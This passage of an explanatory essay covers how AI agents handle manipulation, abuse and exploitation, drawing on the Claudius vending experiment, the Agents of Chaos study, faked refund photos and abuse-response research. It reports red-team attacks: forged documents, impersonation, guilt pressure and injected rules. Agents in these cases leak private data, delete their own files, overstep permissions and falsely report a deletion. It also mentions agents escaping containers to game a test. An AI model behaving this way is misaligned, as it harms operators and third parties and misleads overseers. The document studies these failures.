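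Both agents still accepted unverified claims. When staff voted on a name for the manager, one employee told Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had backed a particular suggestion, and Claudius accepted this. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. The experimenters had to step in to restore Seymour Cash.

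Other mistakes came from ignorance of the law. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that such contracts are illegal. The United States banned them in 1958. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when somebody pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

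Anthropic says its staff were having fun and helping to find flaws. Employees had little reason to feel guilty, because the money they took was the company's and the company welcomed their attempts to take it. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how customers would treat an AI shopkeeper whose owner wanted to make a living.

### Claudius in a newsroom

As the novelty wore off for its own staff, Anthropic invited Wall Street Journal journalists to try the shop for three weeks in November and December 2025. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine there, described the results in an article that the Greek news outlet To Vima republished. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

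The newsroom first used the older model. Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it, until Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 colleagues. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it over several hours, until it announced that everything would be free for a day. Another told it that it had broken a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then, it was more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 spending limit, so the limit evidently didn't stop every large purchase.

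The newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages produced forged company documents in which the board suspended the manager's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash. After discussing it, the two agents accepted the documents as genuine and made everything free again.

The first giveaway shows Claudius's readiness to please under sustained pressure. The invented rule and the forged documents worked because the agents didn't verify them. In each case, Claudius also had permission to make the whole shop free, so one successful person could change the price for everyone. An agent with that permission can be unsafe even if it resists most people. If each of 70 people independently has a 3% chance of talking it into dropping its prices, the chance that at least one succeeds is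 1 − 0.97⁷⁰, or about 88%.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules as its context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) filled up. If they are right, long conversations and large numbers of customers would make this more likely, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic also said that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than its public models.

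To Vima quotes the head of Anthropic's testing team praising the journalists as the "most eloquent red teamers" he had seen. Red teamers attack a system to find its flaws. An ordinary customer has little reason to spend hours, or to forge board papers, to get a free bag of crisps.

### Agents with email and files

Claudius could lose money and stock. The agents tested in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) could also reveal secrets and damage the systems they ran on. Four of the six agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, a chat service, stored files and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers, and they could rewrite their own instructions.

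Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, with encouragement to break them. Each agent had an operator, but other people could contact it too. These are four of the cases in which an outsider's pressure worked:

| Pressure | What the agent did | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| **False identity** | Deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave an impostor administrative control | Unverified claim, excessive permission |
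| **Urgency and blame** | Handed over a list of 124 emails and the contents of nine that had nothing to do with the person asking | Unverified claim, readiness to please |
| **Guilt** | Deleted records, revealed some of what it had stored and agreed to leave the chat server | Readiness to please |
| **Repeated requests** | Disabled its own email to protect an outsider's secret | Readiness to please, excessive permission |

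In the first case, the agent at first recognised the impostor and refused to cooperate, but it accepted the same false identity in a separate conversation, where it had no record of its earlier suspicion. Such a mistake can harm people who never dealt with the agent. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as the operator reported an invented emergency involving serious accusations against a named person. The agent quickly emailed the accusations to its full mailing list.

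The guilt case is harder to classify as deception, because the complaint was genuine. The agent had published the names of six researchers without their consent. It apologised and offered to remove the name of the one who complained, a reasonable remedy. He rejected this and every later offer, and the agent kept making larger concessions, though it refused to erase its memory completely. After more than an hour of promising to leave the server, it agreed at once to stay when its operator said it could.

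Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. Anthropic similarly suspects that helpfulness training made Claudius generous. Neither group tested this by comparing models with and without such training.

The agent that disabled its email first asked for confirmation from the outsider who wanted the secret deleted, not from the operator, who would lose the use of the account. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox. An operator who relied on that report would have had a damaged system and wrongly believed that the secret had been deleted.

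Agents also gave away information that they seemed to recognise as sensitive. One agent had emails containing planted personal details about a fictional operator. It refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but it did not treat the message containing the number as sensitive, and later disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, in response to a broader request.

### What the agents resisted

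Many attempts failed. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even when a researcher presented the request as a harmless exercise. Another refused to alter stored email records, although it had the technical means. A third rejected more than 14 variations on a false claim that somebody had switched off its safety rules.

Two agents also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real operator and said that an impostor had taken over the operator's accounts. They were right to refuse, but they checked the claim by asking for confirmation through the supposedly stolen account, where a thief would have given the same answer. They also dismissed the other forms of proof the researcher offered, so a real operator who had lost access could not have convinced them.

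A second agent can sometimes catch a mistake. When a researcher separately asked two of the agents to move a file, one complied and the other refused. After they read summaries of each other's work, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and the other said it would stop granting such requests. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so agents that share a model don't always make the same mistake, although Claudius and Seymour Cash often did.

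These results can't be used to estimate how often agents give in, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for any example of a serious failure and didn't try to measure a rate. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an operator before one succeeded, and the study doesn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Like the journalists, the participants were invited to attack, so the cases also can't show how often ordinary users would try.

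How severe the damage was depended partly on the permissions the researchers chose to grant. An agent that answers email doesn't usually need permission to delete its own instructions. Both models are also older than today's best models, and the software connecting them to email and files was at an early stage.

### Instructions inside documents

Shapira and colleagues think one weakness comes from how language models take in text, not just from immature software. A model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's orders from sentences in a document that are worded as orders. Placing such sentences where a model will read them is called prompt injection.

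One agent in the study kept a link to a set of rules for running its chat server and consulted them as it worked. An outsider had helped write the rules and could still edit them. After the outsider added new ones, the agent removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It had trusted the document without checking who had changed it, and its power to remove people made this mistake worse. Such attacks don't always succeed. An agent in another test read instructions that a researcher had placed inside an image, identified them as an attempt at manipulation and refused to follow them.

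Some authors and job applicants have tried something similar on AI systems that review papers or screen applications, by including instructions that a human reader is unlikely to notice. Unlike the invited testers, they have something to gain. If the system follows the instructions, they have in effect dictated their own assessment. The harm depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do. A human reviewer who only gets draft comments from it can still notice that the praise doesn't match the paper, but a system that rejects applicants automatically may turn away honest people before anyone has read their applications.

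### Faked photographs in refund claims

The clearest cases of ordinary customers deceiving for gain involve refunds. A court in Hunan, China, convicted a man of fraud after he claimed refunds using AI-generated pictures of rotten or mouldy durians and other expensive fruit. Xiao (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, reports that he obtained more than 100 refunds on goods worth about 16,000 yuan (a little over $2,000) and resold the undamaged fruit. The orders averaged no more than about 160 yuan, small enough for each claim to attract little attention.

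Similar reports have come from several countries. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) describes a pizzeria owner in Los Angeles who caught a customer using an AI-made photograph of a burnt pizza to claim a full refund. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a similar accusation by a café. In Britain, the food safety company Food Alert has seen manipulated images of mould, undercooked meat and foreign objects, according to *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (Food Safety News, 2026).

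Some of the sums are tiny. China Daily describes a buyer in Yiwu who wanted a refund on shoes that cost just over 10 yuan (about $1.50). The seller asked for a video of the buyer cutting up the shoes, and the buyer sent what appeared to be an AI-generated clip. The buyer destroyed the real shoes only after the seller insisted.

In these cases, customers used AI to make false evidence, but it is often unclear whether an AI or a person judged that evidence. The pizzeria owner and the shoe seller were people, and both grew suspicious. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce says that fake pictures of damage can pass online inspection, especially by automated refund systems. This is plausible, but it is not a measured comparison. The reports therefore can't show whether people cheat automated judges more than human ones, as students did in the coin-toss experiment.

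A case Xiao describes suggests how a rigid process can fail even after a person has spotted the fraud. A clothing seller thought a photograph of a supposedly cut-up garment looked wrong, and an AI tool indicated that it might be fake. When she listed the problems, the buyer withdrew the claim, but applied again the next day and asked the sales platform to intervene. The platform accepted the unverified claim and paid the refund with the seller's money, over her objection. A lawyer quoted in the article says that sellers who appeal often meet scripted customer service and mechanical reviews, with no effective way to reach a person.

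Taking a customer's word can still make financial sense for a company. Practical Ecommerce explains that sellers often refund cheap goods without asking for them back, because shipping and inspecting them would cost more than they are worth. Suppose an inspection costs *K*, a refund costs *R*, and a share *f* of claims are false. If inspections catch every false claim, they save an average of *fR* per claim, so they pay for themselves only when *f* is greater than *K*/*R*. With a $10 inspection and a $15 refund, more than two-thirds of claims would have to be false. A company can therefore knowingly tolerate some fraud, but cheap AI images could raise *f* even if the company handles claims the same way.

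There is little good evidence on how common these claims are. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports a finding by Forter that AI-made damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse. But Forter sells fraud protection, and we can infer little about the total from fast growth, since an increase from two cases to twenty is a tenfold rise. The bag maker Bogg told Digiday that it sees such cases only a couple of times a month.

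Bogg can count only the fakes its staff notice. If they catch half, two detected cases a month means about four in total, but if they catch one in ten, it means about twenty. To estimate the real number, a company could take a random sample of the refund claims it would otherwise have paid without question and inspect the goods.

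## How should an agent respond to abuse?

Checking claims and limiting permissions can help against fraud, such as a photograph faked to get a refund, but they won't help against insults, because a customer usually gains nothing by calling an agent an idiot. The agent can ignore the insult, change the subject, apologise, sympathise, object, set a condition for continuing or end the conversation. Researchers have tested most of these responses on users, but mainly with voice assistants from before ChatGPT, where much of the abuse was sexual.

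### What onlookers find appropriate

In 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser sent 109 typical abusive messages to 17 systems, including Alexa, Siri and several chatbots made for adult entertainment. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, 472 people then rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

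| Type of reply | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite refusal** | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.48 |
| **No answer** | (silence) | 0.45 |
| **Joke** | "Dirt, grime" (when asked to talk dirty) | 0.43 |
| **Telling the user off** | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.42 |
| **Changing the subject** | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.41 |
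| **Flirting** | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.34 |
| **Insulting the user back** | (an insult) | 0.34 |

Men, women and every age group rated polite refusal the best reply to abuse overall. They agreed less about the other replies, and raters aged 45 and over thought jokes were the worst. After sexual demands, an evasive answer did slightly better than a refusal. The commercial assistants seldom refused politely. Cortana did so 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

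The raters were onlookers, so their answers show which responses people consider appropriate, not which ones stop abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge that the real test is how users behave after the agent responds.

### What users do next

To study what abusers feel, Chin and colleagues (2020) had participants talk to three agents, one that avoided the abuse, one that showed empathy and one that retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent. They rated it the most capable and the avoiding agent the least. But as *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) points out, the researchers had assigned the participants to threaten, insult or swear at the agents. Somebody who swears on instruction may not feel what a real abuser feels, and guilt reported in a laboratory doesn't always change behaviour.

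Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, tested replies on people who had chosen to be offensive. Their chatbot talked with Alexa users in the United States' summer of 2020 as part of an Amazon competition. When a user said something overtly offensive, the bot picked one type of reply and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then counted the conversations in which the user offended again:

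| Reply | Offended again |
|---|---|
| **Asks "Why did you say that?"** | 95% |
| **Declines to discuss it** | 92% |
| **Objects, then offers a new topic** | 47% |
| **Declines, then offers a new topic** | 47% |
| **Sympathises and apologises, then offers a new topic** | 43% |
| **Declines, uses the user's name, then offers a new topic** | 41% |

Nearly all the benefit came from changing the subject. When a bot only declined, the user had nothing else to talk about and usually offended again in the next message. Adding a question such as "who's your favorite musician?" halved the rate of repeat offences. Human call-centre staff had apparently learned the same thing. Li and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Brahnam in which redirecting abusive callers worked better than ignoring them.

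Users were most likely to offend again after the agent asked "why", but this figure may be inflated because the software counted any message containing a listed phrase as an offence. A user who repeated the phrase while answering the question would count as offending again.

Other differences in the table are less certain. Sympathy's advantage over simply declining is about three points, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Using the person's name helped only when the bot also introduced a new topic, and the bot could use a name only with people who had given one, who may already have been more willing to chat. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), an earlier report on an Alexa competition bot, had found that using the name made matters worse when the bot asked "why", perhaps because it prompted users to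 defend themselves. Li and colleagues found almost no such effect.

They measured behaviour only within one conversation, and with a bot built to chat. A bot can easily offer a new topic to someone who wants to talk about sex. But a customer who is swearing about a missing parcel wants to talk about the parcel, so a question about musicians would probably make things worse. The nearest equivalent for that customer is to offer a next step, such as checking the tracking number again.

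An apology may suit that customer better, and the bot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* apologised when users were more critical than offensive. But none of these experiments tested an apology alone, and the audit by Zeng and colleagues can't show whether apologies help or hurt.

### The case against submissive replies

The reply followed by the fewest repeat offences may not be the best one. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a UNESCO report (2019) which argues that assistants with female voices or names reinforce the idea that women are subservient when they respond to harassment submissively or flirtatiously. On this view, the harm falls on women the user meets later, so the user's satisfaction with the reply is irrelevant.

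Removing abusive language from a model's training data did not solve the problem. One system Cercas Curry and Rieser tested was trained on Reddit posts with the abusive ones removed, but 44% of its replies could still be read as flirting. It answered a remark about watching porn with "Please tell me more about that!"

The "empathetic" reply in the Alexa experiment is open to the same criticism. The bot told users that it would talk about the subject if it could, and added "Sorry to disappoint," apologising to harassers for not joining in. Li and colleagues recommend sympathy with a change of topic, but they also warn that if a bot never marks an offence as inappropriate, users may come to believe such remarks go unnoticed in real life too.

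In their experiment, users who heard an objection before the agent changed the subject offended again about as often as those who heard a neutral refusal. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about four percentage points. If submissive replies harm others, an operator can therefore avoid that harm by having the agent object, with little or no increase in repeat offences, though neither paper tested whether the harm occurs.

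Gu and colleagues go further and propose "respectful resistance". A model would stay neutral rather than servile when a user gives blunt orders. It would answer demeaning messages calmly but firmly instead of complying in silence, and say which norm a request had broken. It would be respectful without flattery and make clear that it is a machine, especially when a person takes over. Such a model might reply, "I'll keep working on the table, but please leave out the insults."

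Gu and colleagues are concerned with users' habits and do not claim that people owe politeness to AI. The proposal is still untested, and they acknowledge that it could have unintended effects. They suggest comparing models trained to defer with models trained to hold their ground, then tracking how users behave.

The proposal may have mixed results. Users might find a lecture from a machine more annoying than silence, especially after the machine has made a mistake. The proposal would also do harm if models mistook most users' ordinary bluntness for contempt.

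### How language models respond

Current models respond to abuse very differently. In July 2026, *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* tested eight models on harmless tasks in English and Chinese. Each scripted conversation had five user messages, which escalated from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained personal abuse. The table shows how many of each model's 48 final replies had each feature. A reply could have several.

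| Model | Ended the exchange for good | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Did some of the work | Objected to the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| **Qwen3 Max** | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 21% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
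| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |

An agent can set a limit and keep working. The share of Grok 4.5's final replies that objected and the share that did some of the task add up to 167%, so at least two-thirds of the replies did both. Claude Fable 5 objected even more often, but rarely did any work in the same reply. It always said it was still available, which is polite but doesn't help a user meet a deadline.

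Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite of what Gu and colleagues want. It often ended the conversation with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here" and never mentioned how the user had behaved. A user who got that reply might not know why the model had stopped helping.

Models almost never ended a conversation early, and none did so in the first three replies. In a smaller comparison where the user stayed frustrated but never used personal insults, models ended only one of 64 conversations. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the models can tell anger from abuse, because the two sets of messages differed in several ways.

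The users in this test were scripts, so the test can't show whether a real person would calm down, apologise, or move to another company's model. The automated judges were given only the last message and reply, and they agreed with human coders much more closely on whether the model had ended the conversation than on the vaguer category of stepping back. A model that writes that it is leaving doesn't necessarily end the conversation, since the user can usually type again.

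### Giving Claude a way out

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do this only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic directs Claude not to do so if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

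The user can't send new messages in the closed conversation but can start another immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't lose a long piece of work.

The feature came mainly from Anthropic's research on whether its models might have welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. The examples are requests for sexual material involving children or for help with terrorism, so most of this evidence concerns harmful requests rather than insults.

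The threshold for ending a conversation seems to have been high. The Decoder tried to trigger the feature for its article *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but the model kept chatting.

There is no published evidence on what users do after Claude closes a chat. The experiments with the robot that avoided children and the self-driving car that punished bullies suggest that leaving can protect a machine without improving how people behave, while a penalty may deter them. Closing a chat is a very light penalty because the user can start another in seconds.

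### The 2026 ban on cruelty

Anthropic then banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" by users toward its models. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the ban on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company means the ban only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose.

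Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative writing, and the testing and study of models. Goa (2026) explains in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that users may still swear at Claude over a broken program or write a torture scene.

*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that Claude enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. Claude can end conversations on the Claude.ai website and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). So the rule changed what users have agreed to more than what happens to them. Goa found no published figures on how often Claude ends a chat, so outsiders can't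 tell whether it does so only in extreme cases.

The announcement drew a backlash. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes arguments over empathy, how much control users should have, and whether anyone should treat software like a person.

### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had criticized the thinking behind such measures three weeks before the ban, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026). He objects mainly to Anthropic training Claude on a document, known as its constitution, in which the company describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman argues that a model trained this way will learn to act as though it is entitled to freedoms and protections. Controlling a system more capable than humanity would already be hard, he says, and might be impossible if the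 system believed it had rights.

Suleyman also thinks the evidence for welfare is circular. If a company trains a model to speak as though it might have an inner life, the model's doubts about its own status come from that training and prove nothing. He considers AI consciousness very unlikely because experience probably evolved to keep living bodies alive. He repeated his warning on a podcast covered by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He also said Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

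This circularity weakens the "apparent distress" that Anthropic observed in Claude Opus 4 as evidence of feelings, because any language model has been trained on many examples of how distressed people talk. If a model were trained to deny having feelings, its denials would not be evidence either.

The argument about control is weaker as an objection to the ban. A rule about what users may do can exist without any model believing it has rights. Ending a chat also gives Claude no power over its operator, who can change or withdraw the feature. Under the constitution, Claude should put human oversight first when its aims conflict. Suleyman could answer that a model trained to care about its own welfare may not keep to that priority once it is powerful enough to ignore it.

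No experiment has settled this. Suleyman's main example is a group of about 1,200 AI agents that broke out of their containers and hacked other systems to raise their score on a test. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. They escaped control without that belief, so the case can't show how much worse the belief would make things. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the passages on welfare and one without, and compare how often each resists correction or shutdown.

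Anthropic's case depends on the precautions having little downside. Even a small chance that Claude can suffer might justify them if they only close a few chats, but it would not be enough if Suleyman is right about training, because the downside could then be enormous.

### Three reasons to set limits

Much of this dispute disappears when an operator has a different reason for setting limits. Each reason favours a different design:

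| Reason | Whom the limit protects | Design it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's habits** | People the user talks to later | Object calmly and say why; never flirt or play along |
| **Quality of service** | The customer and the operator | Fix the problem, offer a next step or a person, keep working |
| **Possible welfare of the model** | The model | Let the model leave; forbid prolonged cruelty |

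Concern for the user's habits makes sense even if Claude feels nothing, so Suleyman could accept it. But it depends on spillover, for which the evidence is limited. It also gives little reason to end a chat without explanation, since the user would learn nothing about what they did wrong.

Quality of service is usually a reason not to end an abusive conversation, except when the abuse reaches people, such as employees who take over from the agent or read the transcripts. An operator can protect these people without taking a view on how machines should be treated.

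When no human is affected, the only reason to let a model leave an abusive conversation is the model's possible welfare. Anthropic's design protects the model only partly, because the same user can open a new chat and start again. The exemption for research needs a separate justification. If cruelty hurts the model, it hurts just as much when a researcher is responsible, so the justification must be that the knowledge gained is worth the harm, much as people argue for some experiments on animals.

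For a refund agent, the first two reasons support much the same reply, one short objection followed by the next step in the refund. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 can already do both in one reply.

### Who gets cut off by mistake

Because real abuse is rare, even a fairly good detector will flag many innocent people. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, an agent that ended the chat at the first flag for profanity, insults or threats would have been wrong about six times out of seven. Requiring several failed attempts to redirect the user first, as Anthropic does, gives most of these people a chance to continue the conversation.

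Some hostile users are in distress. Anthropic's exception for people at risk works only if Claude detects the danger, and a person in crisis may swear at a chatbot without mentioning suicide. The exception also doesn't cover somebody who is desperate but in no immediate danger, such as a tenant trying to stop an eviction before an office closes. An operator in health care, housing or benefits should therefore offer users a way to reach a person before the agent ends a conversation.

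Withdrawing from an abusive user can do more damage when an agent is carrying out a task than when it is only talking. If it withdraws after cancelling a flight but before booking the replacement, the user could be left without a flight. The agent should first finish the booking, or at least restore the original one.

Hostility is also a complaint, and it often follows a failure by the AI. If agents just end hostile conversations, the operator will see fewer angry messages and may believe that the service has improved, even though the faults remain. The operator would get a better measure by having a person read a random sample of the closed chats and count how many began with a wrong answer.

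## How should an agent cooperate with people who may exploit it?

A polite customer can still exploit an agent by accepting everything it offers and giving nothing back. Whether the customer gains from this depends on how the agent responds. We can work this out with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos used. Each player earns 30 points per round if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the cooperator nothing. Each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

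A person playing against a grim-trigger agent, which never cooperates again after a defection, earns 150 points on average by always cooperating and only 105 by always defecting. If the agent always cooperates, the person still earns 150 by always cooperating, but earns 37 × 5 = 185 by always defecting. Always defecting therefore earns a person 45 points less than always cooperating against grim trigger, but 35 points more against an agent that always cooperates.

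Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, deters constant defection as well as grim trigger does:

| Agent's rule | Person always cooperates | Person always defects | What the agent earns from a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 150 | 185 | 0 |
| **Grim trigger** | 150 | 105 | 68 |
| **Tit for tat** | 150 | 105 | 68 |

### Mistakes and one-off encounters

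These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a person defects by accident in the first round and then wants to cooperate. If the agent plays tit for tat, it retaliates once and then cooperates again, so the person earns 133 points on average and the agent about 126. If the agent plays grim trigger, the person can earn at most 105, which leaves the agent with 68.

The agent can also make mistakes. If it wrongly records one cooperative move in 20 as a defection, the chance in each round that it makes this error and has a later round in which to punish the person is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The chance that play continues without an error is 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. Over a whole game, a grim-trigger agent would therefore punish 0.04/(1 − 0.76), or one in six, of the people who cooperated throughout.

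A forgiving rule is therefore the better choice in this game, but a language model may not choose it unprompted. When Anwar and Georgalos had people play against GPT-5.2 without chat, the model punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, while people averaged between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds.

The threat of retaliation also works only on people who expect to come back. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters a selfish person only if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35%. A tourist who will never use the shop again gains by defecting, whatever the agent threatens. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the small open models it tested either cooperated a lot with both kinds of partner or cooperated more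 when partners changed. An agent built on such a model could be at least as generous to strangers as to regular customers, although strangers have less reason to cooperate in return.

The calculations also leave out conscience. In the 2021 Trust game, about a third of second players repaid an AI even though betraying it carried no risk.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

One-off encounters are the harder problem, because the agent can't retaliate. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang and colleagues had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with each other and the rest with GPT-4 agents. The researchers told half of the students whether their partners were humans or machines, and told the other half only that their partners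 might be either. The results below come from the half who knew, with 144 students for each type of partner.

Each agent had one of three personas. The selfish agent was told to care only about its own payoff, and the cooperative agent to care about its partner's payoff and feelings too. The fair agent was told to value fairness and both sides' payoffs, while giving its own somewhat more weight. No agent was told to cooperate, defect or keep its promises.

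Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as humans did. People cooperated with them 3.8 percentage points less often than with each other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was 16.9 points for the cooperative agents (0.52 standard deviations) and 26.5 points for the selfish ones. Calling the fair agents' result "human-level" is slightly generous, because the confidence interval includes a gap of up to 13 points.

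People often agreed to cooperate and then defected:

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the participant broke | Agreements the partner broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| **Fair agent** | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| **Cooperative agent** | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| **Selfish agent** | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Participants made an agreement and kept it in 41% of rounds with human partners, 38% with fair agents and 26% with cooperative agents, calculated by multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements participants kept. The fair agents nearly matched humans because they reached more agreements. People still broke agreements with them more often than with each other, so some of the machine penalty remained.

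### The role of perceived norms

After the games, Wang and colleagues offered participants a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in the same situation had cooperated. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, above even those who had played with humans. Those who had played with cooperative agents were split, with some expecting others to cooperate in return and some expecting them to exploit the agents.

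These guesses predicted participants' own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured. The researchers conclude that the fair agents established cooperation as a norm. On this account, people treat an agent decently when they think others do. If so, an operator might reduce exploitation by telling customers, truthfully, that most people keep their side of a deal with its agent.

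However, participants guessed after playing, and those who had cooperated may have assumed that others had too. Their guesses were also about what others did, which can differ from what people think they should do. And among participants who made similar guesses, some groups cooperated less with agents than with humans, so a person may believe that most people treat an agent well and still feel less obliged to do so themselves.

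### Fairness or broken promises?

The fair agents broke almost one agreement in ten, while the less successful cooperative agents kept every one. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve in which people cooperate most with agents that occasionally break promises, and less with agents that never or often break them. But the curve pools all three personas. Since cooperative agents never broke promises and selfish agents usually did, it may mostly reflect the difference between the personas.

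The agent's broken promises can't have deterred defection, because participants met a new partner every round and the agent never broke its word in response to an earlier defection. The risk of a broken promise also gave selfish people more reason to defect, since in this game defecting earned 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated and 30 more if the partner defected.

The breaches may instead have changed what people thought of the agents. Participants exploited the cooperative agents more than the fair ones, even though they rated them as more trustworthy and their messages as clearer and more courteous. They also rated the cooperative agents as less intelligent. Perhaps people see an agent that always cooperates as gullible and take one that sometimes refuses more seriously. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning thought the agents mostly broke agreements to avoid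 risk or an unequal result, and people might see that as fair. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the personas differed in their motives, messages and promise-keeping all at once.

The fair agents may also have done better because students in Xi'an were more cooperative. In the half of the experiment where participants knew what their partners were, the researchers tested the fair agents in Xi'an in March and all the other partners in Kunming in April and May. In the other half, the fair agents led the cooperative agents by only four points, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the participants in those two groups also came from different cities.

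A better experiment would randomly assign people in the same laboratory to fair agents that always keep their promises, fair agents that sometimes break them, or cooperative agents that break them just as often. Even if breaking promises helped, it would be a bad policy for an operator, because an agent that promises a customer £20 and then withholds it has deceived that customer on the operator's behalf.

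### Stating the conditions openly

An agent can refuse to be exploited without breaking its word if it makes only conditional promises. It might tell a partner, "I'll cooperate as long as you do. If you stop, I'll stop in the next round."

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 announced its strategy without being prompted to. When there was one chat before each game, it stated a rule for how it would play in 98% of its chat contributions. About half of the contributions stated a version of tit for tat, and 17% threatened permanent retaliation. The model then seldom defected first, and cooperation was high. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that being open about a strategy and sticking to it may matter more than how rich the conversation is. This is the best evidence that honest conditions can achieve what broken promises appeared to achieve among the fair agents. But the experiment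 doesn't separate the effect of the stated rule from that of the rest of the conversation. Researchers could separate the two by letting one group chat with a model that never states a rule and showing another group the rule without any chat.

The model did not always keep its word either. When players could chat before every round, those who had threatened to punish did so in only half of the cases where the other player had just defected, and nearly all of these threats came from the model. It may sometimes have agreed in the chat to start afresh, which would be forgiving rather than dishonest. Still, people may stop taking an agent's threats seriously if they learn that it doesn't carry them out.

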